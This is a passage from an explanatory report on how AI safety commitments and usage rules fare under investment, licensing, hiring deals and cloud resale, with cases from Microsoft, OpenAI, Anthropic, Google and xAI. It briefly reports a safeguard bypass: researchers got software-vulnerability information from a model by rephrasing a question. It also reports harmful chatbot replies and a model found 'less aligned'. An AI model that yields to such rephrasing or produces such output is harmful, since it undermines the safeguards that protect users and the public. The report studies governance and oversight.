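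Microsoft sold its stake anyway and stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition. It explained that such investments "do not generally allow for the level of oversight or control" that it has over its own technology. Microsoft reached this conclusion even though it had better terms than many small investors get. AnyVision had accepted Microsoft's principles, given it audit rights and, after the allegations, agreed to a board-level compliance review.

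If those terms weren't enough, a company's general promise that its investees will follow its principles is worth little without similar terms. The investor first has to find out what the start-up is doing. Microsoft ordered its audit of AnyVision after journalists published allegations, and the work took about five months. Microsoft had said it would "end our relationship" if the auditors found a breach. Selling its stake would have ended Microsoft's share of the profit, but AnyVision would have kept its software and customers.

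Microsoft's new policy is easier to keep because refusing to invest in a whole category of business requires much less monitoring. A start-up could still enter the category after taking the money, so the investor would need a rule for that case too. The policy also doesn't cover minority investments in other sensitive technologies.

Microsoft said it would focus instead on commercial relationships, which it expected to give it more control. Its experience with Israel's Ministry of Defense, a cloud customer, shows a limit to that control. In 2025 Microsoft investigated press reports that the ministry was using its services for mass surveillance. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* explains that the company and its lawyers worked from Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the ministry's content, out of respect for customer privacy. The auditors in the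 AnyVision case had seen more. However, a supplier has a stronger remedy than a shareholder because it can switch off the service.

### The large stakes in AI developers

The biggest minority stakes are now in companies that train frontier models. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its filings describe its investors' stakes in unusual detail. The Amazon and Google figures below come from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), the Nvidia figure from Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and the older OpenAI figure from Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*.

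| Investor | Developer | Size of investment | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% if it converts all its loan notes into shares | None on general matters |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | None on general matters |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10 billion of shares in the November 2026 private sale | None on general matters |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | An undisclosed part of the same $26 billion sale | None on general matters |
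| Microsoft | OpenAI | About $14 billion invested by March 2025 | Thurrott says only that it had little control |

Amazon and Google had together invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, and their shares were worth about $308 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their class of shares as held mainly by "strategic business partners". These shares carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but generally gain a vote only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

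Amazon and Google's lack of control over Anthropic may help safety, because Anthropic has its own safety policy and the two investors can't vote out directors who delay a profitable model. Cogniac was different, because an investor without control can do little to supply safety commitments that a start-up lacks.

Investors can have influence without votes. In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether Google had such influence over Anthropic. It explained that a minority investor might sway a company through its expertise, through supplies the company depends on, or by threatening to withdraw a loan. Google had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but it had no board seat, and the supply and funding agreements did not require its consent to Anthropic's decisions. After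 reviewing internal documents, the regulator found no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google and concluded that Google did not have material influence.

That decision concerned Anthropic's commercial policy, not its safety policy, and the two companies have since become much more closely tied. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Suppliers that also own shares have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cautions that having these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

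The conditions investors are known to have attached to this money are commercial. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue and that Amazon's funding depended on computing capacity. The chip maker AMD tied its investment to the delivery and use of its chips. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the published contracts, so the hidden text could include a safety condition. On the public evidence, AnyVision remains a clearer example of an investor imposing its AI principles than any of these much larger deals.

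Conditions on future payments also stop binding a company once the investor pays. When Anthropic went public, Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares that counted towards money they had promised Anthropic if it met certain conditions. As Zinner points out, Anthropic no longer had to meet those conditions to receive the money. A safety condition attached only to the release of that money would have lapsed too.

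Amazon's conduct in June 2026 suggests that an investor can also act on a safety concern by reporting it to the government, which doesn't require a vote or a safety clause in its contract. According to press accounts collected in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon researchers found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities from Anthropic's Fable 5 model by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, and the government then imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take the model offline. Some reports suggested that Amazon had told Anthropic first. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor, and analysts noted that Amazon sells competing models, so its motives are open to dispute.

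## Joint deployment and licence-and-hire deals

A company that has a copy of an AI developer's model and a licence to use it can release the model without owning any shares in the developer. If the developer has promised to test its models before release, that promise protects the public only if the licensee also waits for the tests. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint review board to deal with this problem.

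In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the start-up. Any safety commitments the start-up made remain with it, even though the people who would have carried them out now work for the large company.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI became partners in 2019. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft built the models into products such as the Bing search engine, so either company could be the first to release a new model to the public.

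The companies therefore created the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft (2023) described in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit. They set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its later use in products. Teams from both companies prepared a file for the board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then ran a separate review of the finished product, during which it could add safeguards such as content filters and test whether they worked.

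In its own statement for the summit, OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models" above a certain capability, whereas Microsoft described only a review. Under OpenAI's description, the board could stop a release, while under Microsoft's it might only give advice. Microsoft's description doesn't specify the capability levels, the board's members or what would happen if the partners disagreed.

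The arrangement also relied on each company to bring its own releases to the board. OpenAI could not give orders to Microsoft's engineers. Once they had a copy of a model, OpenAI could stop them from using it only by persuading them or by enforcing whatever rights it had under the contract.

### The 2022 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023.

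Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said publicly in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft went ahead without the board's approval (Roose, 2024). He added that the board found out from reports of Bing behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said more research had shown that Bing had run "a small flight", a trial on a limited group of users, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. Shaw confirmed a critic's account that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand, and said the board approved it later.

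A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, added details in April 2026. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they found that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI's non-profit, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Somebody at OpenAI must have known of the plan to have advised against it, so the information failed to reach the directors even within OpenAI.

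Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified about the test in May 2026. Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May because he had sued too late, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. The verdict therefore did not settle what the test meant for OpenAI's mission.

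The known complaints from India fit Campbell's view of the risk. In February 2023 Semafor, a news site, found a forum post from a user whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". That reply may not have come from GPT-4, because Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India with older models since late 2020.

Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's models in its products, but the public terms do not show whether the contract required the board's approval. The Indian test bypassed a private procedure but broke no joint public commitment, because neither company had signed one yet. The first came in July 2023, and its red-teaming promise applied only to "major" public releases, so it might not have covered a small trial.

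That procedure may also have been looser in 2022. Microsoft dated the board's procedures to 2021, but Shaw said in 2024 that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first GPT-4 release, in early 2023. Still, the later approval suggests Microsoft accepted that a trial on real users needed approval.

Microsoft was a party to the board, so skipping it looks more like a failure to follow an agreed procedure than a way around one. OpenAI, however, had not released the model, which reached the public through a company OpenAI did not control. A promise by OpenAI about its own releases could not have prevented this unless Microsoft had also agreed to keep it.

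Microsoft's public description of the board in October 2023 was also incomplete. Microsoft correctly gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that had gone through review, but did not mention that Indian users had received an early version before that review.

Some of the joint board's problems arose inside OpenAI and had little to do with the boundary between the companies. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.

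Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave similar evidence in the Musk case. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). If these accounts are right, merging the two companies would not have made the reviews reliable.

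Board approval did not always mean that both partners were comfortable, either. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about putting the early model into Bing because it gave "inaccurate or bizarre" answers. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway in February 2023, and Shaw said the board's predecessor had approved the launch.

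### What Microsoft's licence allows

Microsoft could run the Indian test because OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. Microsoft had held an exclusive licence to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020. Its rights also allowed it to sell access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, which is how the Pentagon got access to them.

Until 2025 the licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) to protect OpenAI's mission. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its non-profit board would decide when the company had built such a system. In theory, the board could have kept the most powerful, and probably most dangerous, models from Microsoft.

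The October 2025 restructuring removed that limit. OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI's announcement does not define the guardrails or specify who decides whether they are appropriate, and it gives no role to the Deployment Safety Board.

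Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research end sooner, when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that these rights cover confidential development methods and models meant only for research or internal use. They don't cover model weights, architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, which Microsoft keeps its rights to under separate terms.

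A licensee with access to a model's weights and fine-tuning code can train the finished model further and change how it behaves. It could add safeguards or weaken the ones the developer trained in. There is no evidence that Microsoft has used its rights to weaken OpenAI's safeguards, but OpenAI's promises about how its models behave cannot be complete if another company can retrain them.

In a joint statement published by Microsoft after the restructuring, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology remained exclusive. In April 2026 they made the licence non-exclusive. Microsoft kept its rights through 2032, while OpenAI became free to license its models to others. Each new licensee could also be able to release an OpenAI model, and a board run by Microsoft and OpenAI would have no authority over that licensee.

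OpenAI has a stronger check on its own releases. OpenAI (2025) reported that its Safety and Security Committee "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The published terms don't make clear whether Microsoft would also have to wait if the committee delayed a model whose weights Microsoft already had.

Microsoft would still have to judge the model against its own thresholds, because it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and has a frontier safety framework. The public would then depend on two companies applying two sets of rules to the same model, and the model could be released as soon as the less cautious company approved it.

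### Inflection and Microsoft

Inflection, which had trained its own models and made a chatbot called Pi, was one of the seven companies that accepted the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight months later Microsoft, already one of its investors, hired most of its staff.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI. Press reports put Microsoft's payment at about $650 million, nearly all of it for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company under a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling AI tools to businesses.

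The agreement gave Microsoft the right to use Inflection's models and allowed it to hire the team. Public accounts of the deal do not mention Inflection's safety commitments. The White House text had no provision for a signatory that lost its staff, so the commitments stayed with Inflection.

That May, two months after the deal, Inflection also signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025. None of the twelve frameworks that METR compared came from Inflection. By late 2024, White was saying publicly that the company had stopped competing to build the most advanced models.

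Inflection appears to have failed to keep its promise to publish a framework, since the Seoul text made no exception for a signatory that left the frontier. Its other promises probably lapsed in practice. Inflection did not have to withdraw or break its commitment to test frontier models, because that commitment requires nothing of a company that no longer makes any.

The loss to the public was small here because Microsoft had also signed both sets of commitments. Any model Suleyman's team builds at Microsoft is a Microsoft model, so Microsoft's commitments cover it if it is powerful enough. If the team had joined a company that had made no such commitments, none would have covered the models it built there.

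Scale AI, which signed the White House commitments in September 2023, came close to the same position in June 2025, when Meta hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake. But most of Scale's employees stayed, and its main business was preparing training data, which the commitments about powerful new models barely covered.

### Character.AI and Google

Google's deal with Character.AI brought back two engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left in 2021 after Google declined to release the chatbot they had built there. Executives held it back partly because of concerns about safety and fairness, according to the Wall Street Journal. The two then founded Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play invented or famous characters.

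In August 2024 Google rehired both founders of Character.AI and took on about 30 of the start-up's roughly 130 employees. It also obtained a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's language models. The Wall Street Journal put the total payment at $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept the app, its users and responsibility for their safety.

Character.AI had signed none of the joint commitments. Google had signed the ones from July 2023 and May 2024, and its AI Principles at the time included the aim of building and testing AI for safety. But these promises covered Google's own AI, and Google did not run Character.AI's app before or after the deal.

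Two months later Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia alleged that he had become dependent on a Character.AI chatbot and that the product was dangerously designed.

Google argued that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed any part of the app. Google said elsewhere that it had no ownership stake in Character.AI.

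In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the claims, including claims against Google. At that stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they could make the defendant liable. Conway held that Google could plausibly be liable as the maker of a component if it had helped to build its own language model into the app, and for aiding Character.AI if it had supplied computing power while knowing that the product was defective.

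Both theories concerned what Google itself had allegedly done, so its lack of a shareholding was not a complete defence. It would have mattered a great deal if Garcia had argued only that Google owned the company.

In January 2026 the parties disclosed that they had agreed to settle, and families with similar cases in other states settled too. The terms are private. No court decided whether Garcia's allegations against Google were true, so the ruling shows only that a claim of this kind can survive an early challenge.

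The case is also limited as evidence about licence-and-hire deals, because Setzer died five months before Google's deal, so the deal cannot have contributed to his death. The founders' departure from Google in 2021 is closer to routing around a safety decision, because a kind of product that Google had held back then reached the public through another company. But the founders left over Google's refusal, and there is no evidence that Google arranged their departure to get the product released.

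By 2024 Google could gain from Character.AI's research without becoming responsible for its app. The start-up still acted on safety after losing its founders, barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. By then it faced several lawsuits and pressure from regulators, which may have influenced that decision more than any commitment did.

### How competition authorities have treated the deals

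Speed is one reason to prefer a licence and job offers to a purchase. In the United States, companies must notify the competition authorities before large purchases of shares or assets and then wait for clearance. Hiring people does not count as buying an asset, and a non-exclusive licence generally doesn't either. Critics suspect that some companies choose this structure to avoid review, but it also lets a company avoid taking on a start-up's debts and unwanted businesses.

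European authorities treated the Inflection deal as a merger despite its form, as this table shows. The table also includes the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership, which raised a related question about control.

| Authority and date | Deal | Did it count as a merger? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition and Markets Authority, Britain, September 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | Yes | Cleared |
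| European Commission, September 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | Yes | No ruling, because the member states that had requested a review withdrew their requests |
| Federal Cartel Office, Germany, November 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection | Yes | No power to review, because Inflection did too little business in Germany |
| Competition and Markets Authority, Britain, March 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI | No | No merger investigation |
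| Department of Justice, United States, May 2025 | Google and Character.AI | No public finding | Press reports of an inquiry |

The British regulator reasoned that a business can consist of a team and its know-how. Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team and licensed the technology they had built, so it had acquired at least part of a business without buying the company. Microsoft had argued that hiring talent should not count as a merger. The regulator then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to do much harm.

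These authorities' approach is useful for interpreting a start-up's safety commitments, although none of them was asking what should happen to those commitments. A promise that passes to "any company that acquires us" would probably not cover a deal like Inflection's if "acquires" means buying shares, but it would if "acquires" has the meaning the British regulator gave to "merger".

In the OpenAI case, the same regulator concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. Material influence is the lowest level of power over another company that British merger law recognises, and the regulator had not found it in Google's dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI had no comparable influence over Microsoft, even though Microsoft held copies of OpenAI's models.

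## Selling a model through another company's cloud

A developer's usage policy sets rules on what customers may do with its models, but it binds only the customers who agree to it. Many businesses and government agencies buy access to the models from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, along with their storage and computing, so they never deal with the developer.

Suppose Alder Labs' usage policy forbids military use, and it supplies its model to a cloud company called Elm. Fir, a software integrator, builds a planning tool that runs the model on Elm's cloud, and sells the tool to an army. The army's contract is with Fir, Fir's is with Elm, and Elm's is with Alder Labs. Alder Labs' ban binds the army only if Elm must impose it on Fir and Fir must impose it on the army.

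Even then, somebody has to notice a breach. The model runs on Elm's computers, so Elm can record what the army asks it, but Alder Labs learns only what Elm passes on. Elm can also close Fir's account, while Alder Labs may only be able to complain or withhold its next model. If the army runs the tool on its own closed network, Elm may not be able to see how it is used either.

### OpenAI's military ban and Microsoft's cloud

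Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) interpreted this as ruling out any official use by the US Department of Defense.

Microsoft's licence let it sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Azure OpenAI. In June 2023, while the ban was still in force, Microsoft opened that service to American government agencies. The Defense Department was already a customer of Microsoft's government cloud, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023). An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's unit for gathering and sharing military research, told Bloomberg that the unit would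 experiment with the models.

These agencies accepted Microsoft's rules instead of OpenAI's. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* does not ban military use, although it forbids facial recognition for American police, software that infers emotions from faces, and chatbots for companionship. It also forbids content that "can inflict harm on individuals or society", but Microsoft openly sells to armed forces and evidently doesn't think this rule excludes them. The broader code that Microsoft adopted in 2025 does not ban military use either.

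OpenAI could not see what the agencies were doing. Microsoft tells Azure customers that their prompts and the models' answers are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft's software checks the prompts and answers for abuse, and authorised Microsoft employees can read a sample of what it flags. Customers can apply to have Microsoft stop storing this material and having people review it, though automated checks may continue.

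In 2023 Microsoft recommended that government customers make this application. At the time, the models ran in Microsoft's commercial cloud, and Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* explained that the step would ensure no logs of government prompts remained there. This protected confidential information but left fewer people able to notice misuse. Microsoft's later documentation for its government cloud states that some abuse monitoring is not enabled there and that the customer is responsible for detecting violations. Automated content filters remain on by default, and agencies can apply to change them.

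### The DALL-E slides and the Pentagon's tests

In October 2023 the US Space Force hosted a training seminar on AI for Defense Department staff in Los Angeles. A Microsoft employee presented slides on "common" federal uses of OpenAI's models. One use was creating images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, "to train battle management systems". These systems give commanders an overview of a battle and help them coordinate troop movements and strikes. Artificial pictures of airstrips or tank columns could help the software recognise real ones.

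The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* published the slides in April 2024. Microsoft replied that it had pitched the idea but had not begun work on it, and called it an example of "potential use cases". The company did not explain why the slide had called the use common. No evidence has emerged that anyone trained a battle management system this way.

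OpenAI and Microsoft gave different answers about whose rules applied. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its policies prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or injure people, and that it had not been involved in the presentation. Microsoft told The Intercept that if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a Microsoft contract, Microsoft's policies would apply. OpenAI's statement was accurate about its own customers, but it gave no protection against the sale proposed in the slides.

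In March 2026, WIRED reported that the Pentagon had experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023, before OpenAI lifted its ban. WIRED relied on unnamed sources for the tests, but spokespeople for OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that OpenAI's policies had not covered Azure OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson said the service became available to the government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms, without specifying when the Pentagon got access.

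Bloomberg's June 2023 report supports WIRED's account because it names a Defense Department unit and includes an official's confirmation. But the official was describing a plan, and there is no public record of what the unit did with the models.

OpenAI's ban on military use stayed on its website while Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to the Pentagon under rules that allowed such use. This is a clear case of routing around a commitment, but nothing suggests that either company arranged the resale to escape the ban, and Microsoft announced the government service openly.

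The tests may have been harmless. The Defense Technical Information Center handles research documents, and Microsoft advertised the service for tasks like answering research questions, writing code and summarising field reports. The ban covered activity with a "high risk of physical harm", so the unit could have argued that summarising papers was allowed even under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI did not settle how broad the ban was, and in 2023 it would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban as the Pentagon's interest grew.

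OpenAI could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding a sentence to its policy page explaining that Azure customers followed Microsoft's rules. It had seven months to do so between Microsoft's announcement and the removal of the ban. Extending the ban to Azure would have been harder, because Microsoft would have had to agree to impose it on its own customers.

### What changed when OpenAI removed the ban

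OpenAI dropped the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy in January 2024 as part of a wider rewrite. The new version barred users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

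The change did not affect agencies that bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft, since the ban had never applied to them, but it let OpenAI sell directly to the military. In June 2025 OpenAI announced a Pentagon pilot worth up to $200 million, and in February 2026 it made ChatGPT available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Later that month it agreed to supply models for classified systems.

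Sales through other companies also continued, sometimes with an extra company in the chain. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military contracts, partnered to offer AI services, including GPT-4, to American defence and intelligence agencies in classified settings (Lazzaro, 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*). OpenAI still prohibited its own customers from developing weapons. That rule would apply to an agency here only if both Microsoft and Palantir had included it in their contracts, which they haven't published.

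By April 2025 Microsoft (2025) had authorisation to run Azure OpenAI for government work at every classification level.

### Which of Anthropic's rules follow Claude

Anthropic also sells its Claude models through other companies' clouds, but its rules still apply to ordinary customers there. Amazon hosts Claude on its Bedrock service, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* identifies Anthropic as the seller, so a customer that uses Claude there has a contract with Anthropic itself. Under the August 2025 version of that contract, customers and their users must follow Anthropic's Usage Policy, and customers must answer reasonable questions about their use. Customers cannot resell the service without approval. Anthropic can suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the policy.

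By contrast, Amazon itself sells the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on the same service, under licences that Alibaba has published. A customer can therefore switch from Claude to Qwen, where Anthropic's rules do not apply, without changing cloud company.

Anthropic used to have the right to demand compliance but much less ability to check it. Under the March 2024 terms for Google's cloud (Anthropic, 2024), it received data such as the volume of a customer's use, but not the content. Volume alone would not distinguish a customer planning a cyberattack from one writing advertisements. Under an older version of the Bedrock terms, Anthropic would also be notified when a customer submitted harmful material, but the August 2025 version has no such clause. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* for the two clouds stated that it had no technical access to customers' content there.

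In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring customers of its most capable models to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that "these policies follow the model," so the requirement included customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds who had previously arranged for no data to be kept. Automated systems check the records because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests.

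Older Claude models are exempt from the change, and eligible customers can temporarily use some of the newest models without having their data kept. Anthropic's Usage Policy and real-time filters still apply to those customers. Anthropic is developing an alternative that would let customers store the monitoring records in a cloud they control. The change shows that a developer can extend monitoring, as well as written rules, to customers who reach its models through another company.

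### Claude on classified military networks

Anthropic has less control over the military's use of Claude. In June 2024 it announced that it could make contractual exceptions to its Usage Policy for selected government agencies, allowing uses such as lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations. The exceptions do not appear in the public Bedrock terms, so readers can't tell from those terms which rules a particular agency has accepted.

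In late 2024 Claude became available on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to the "secret" level, Scientific American reported. Amazon supplied the cloud, so Claude reached the Pentagon through two other companies. Anthropic later listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude, so it knew broadly how the military used the model. It had also built custom models for national security customers.

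The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the American military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not say whether the military had used Claude in any specific operation, but said that every use had to comply with its policies.

By then Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over those policies. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "all lawful uses" of their models. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI had agreed and had removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI also agreed but supplied the same ChatGPT everyone else used, which could still refuse some requests.

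In talks that collapsed in February 2026, Anthropic insisted on excluding the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged that decision in federal court, stating in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that its Usage Policy had always conveyed that Claude should not be used for these two applications.

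In a separate appeal that April, Anthropic told the court that once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, the company had no visibility into it, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon could test each model before deploying it. Anthropic also denied being able to manipulate Claude on classified networks, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

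Anthropic had a legal reason to stress this, because it was answering the charge that it might interfere with military operations. But the same facts weaken its assurance that every use complies with its policies. If it cannot see what the Pentagon does with Claude, it can learn of a breach only from the Pentagon, a contractor or a leak.

The appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The ruling doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of what happens after deployment, because the company trains each new version of Claude and could change its behaviour before delivery. Refusals trained into a model are also the only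 safeguard that keeps working on a network the developer can't reach.

The routes compare as follows.

| Route to the customer | Whose usage rules apply | Who can check the use | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's models, bought from OpenAI | OpenAI's | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's commercial cloud | Microsoft's | Microsoft, with less access if it has approved an exemption | Microsoft |
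| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's government cloud | Microsoft's | Mainly the agency itself | Microsoft |
| Claude on Amazon's cloud | Anthropic's | Anthropic, for its most capable models since June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Claude on classified military networks | Anthropic's, with any exceptions it has agreed | The Pentagon, but not Anthropic | The Pentagon, but not Anthropic |

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

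Microsoft's dealings with Israel show that a cloud company can stop a military customer even when the developer can't. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level in the week before the Hamas attack of October 2023. OpenAI said it had no partnership with Israel's military.

In May 2025 Microsoft said that reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the military did on clouds run by other companies.

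That August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed only its own business records and found support for parts of the reporting, including that Israel's defence ministry used its storage in the Netherlands and its AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. He cited a rule against using Microsoft's technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

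Microsoft could still enforce this rule because the unit's data was on Microsoft's computers. But it acted only after journalists described a use that it had not identified in its May announcement. Microsoft's respect for customers' privacy is valuable, since hospitals and newspapers use the same cloud, but it means the company may need an outside tip before it can enforce its terms.

The cut-off also had limited effect. Microsoft continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented on the plan.

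### Microsoft's slower release of Grok 4

A cloud company can also be more cautious than the developer whose model it sells. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after its Grok chatbot had praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X. Microsoft did not put the new model on general sale through Azure until September.

Microsoft had moved faster with earlier models than with Grok 4. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed engineers to make DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 3 available quickly, Warren (2025) reported in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. When Microsoft's red team tested Grok 4, it got results that one account called "ugly", so the company planned a private preview for selected customers, according to Çıtak (2025) in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*. Microsoft later made the model generally available, Tom's Hardware reported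 in *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*.

Microsoft's launch announcement, *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, said the company had spent a month working with xAI on safety. Microsoft turned on its own content filter by default. The announcement praised Grok 4's "exceptional performance" and referred readers to a separate model card for safety information.

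That card, Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), was much blunter. Microsoft had found the model "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and sold the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests. Microsoft warned that its filter might not catch every kind of harm and told customers to run their own evaluations before using the model.

Azure customers therefore received a filter and a warning that xAI's own release lacked. Anyone unwilling to wait could still get Grok 4 from xAI, so Microsoft's caution protected only its own customers. This caution was also voluntary, and Microsoft still sold a model that had done worse than others in its tests.

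### Whether cloud companies' safety frameworks cover other developers' models

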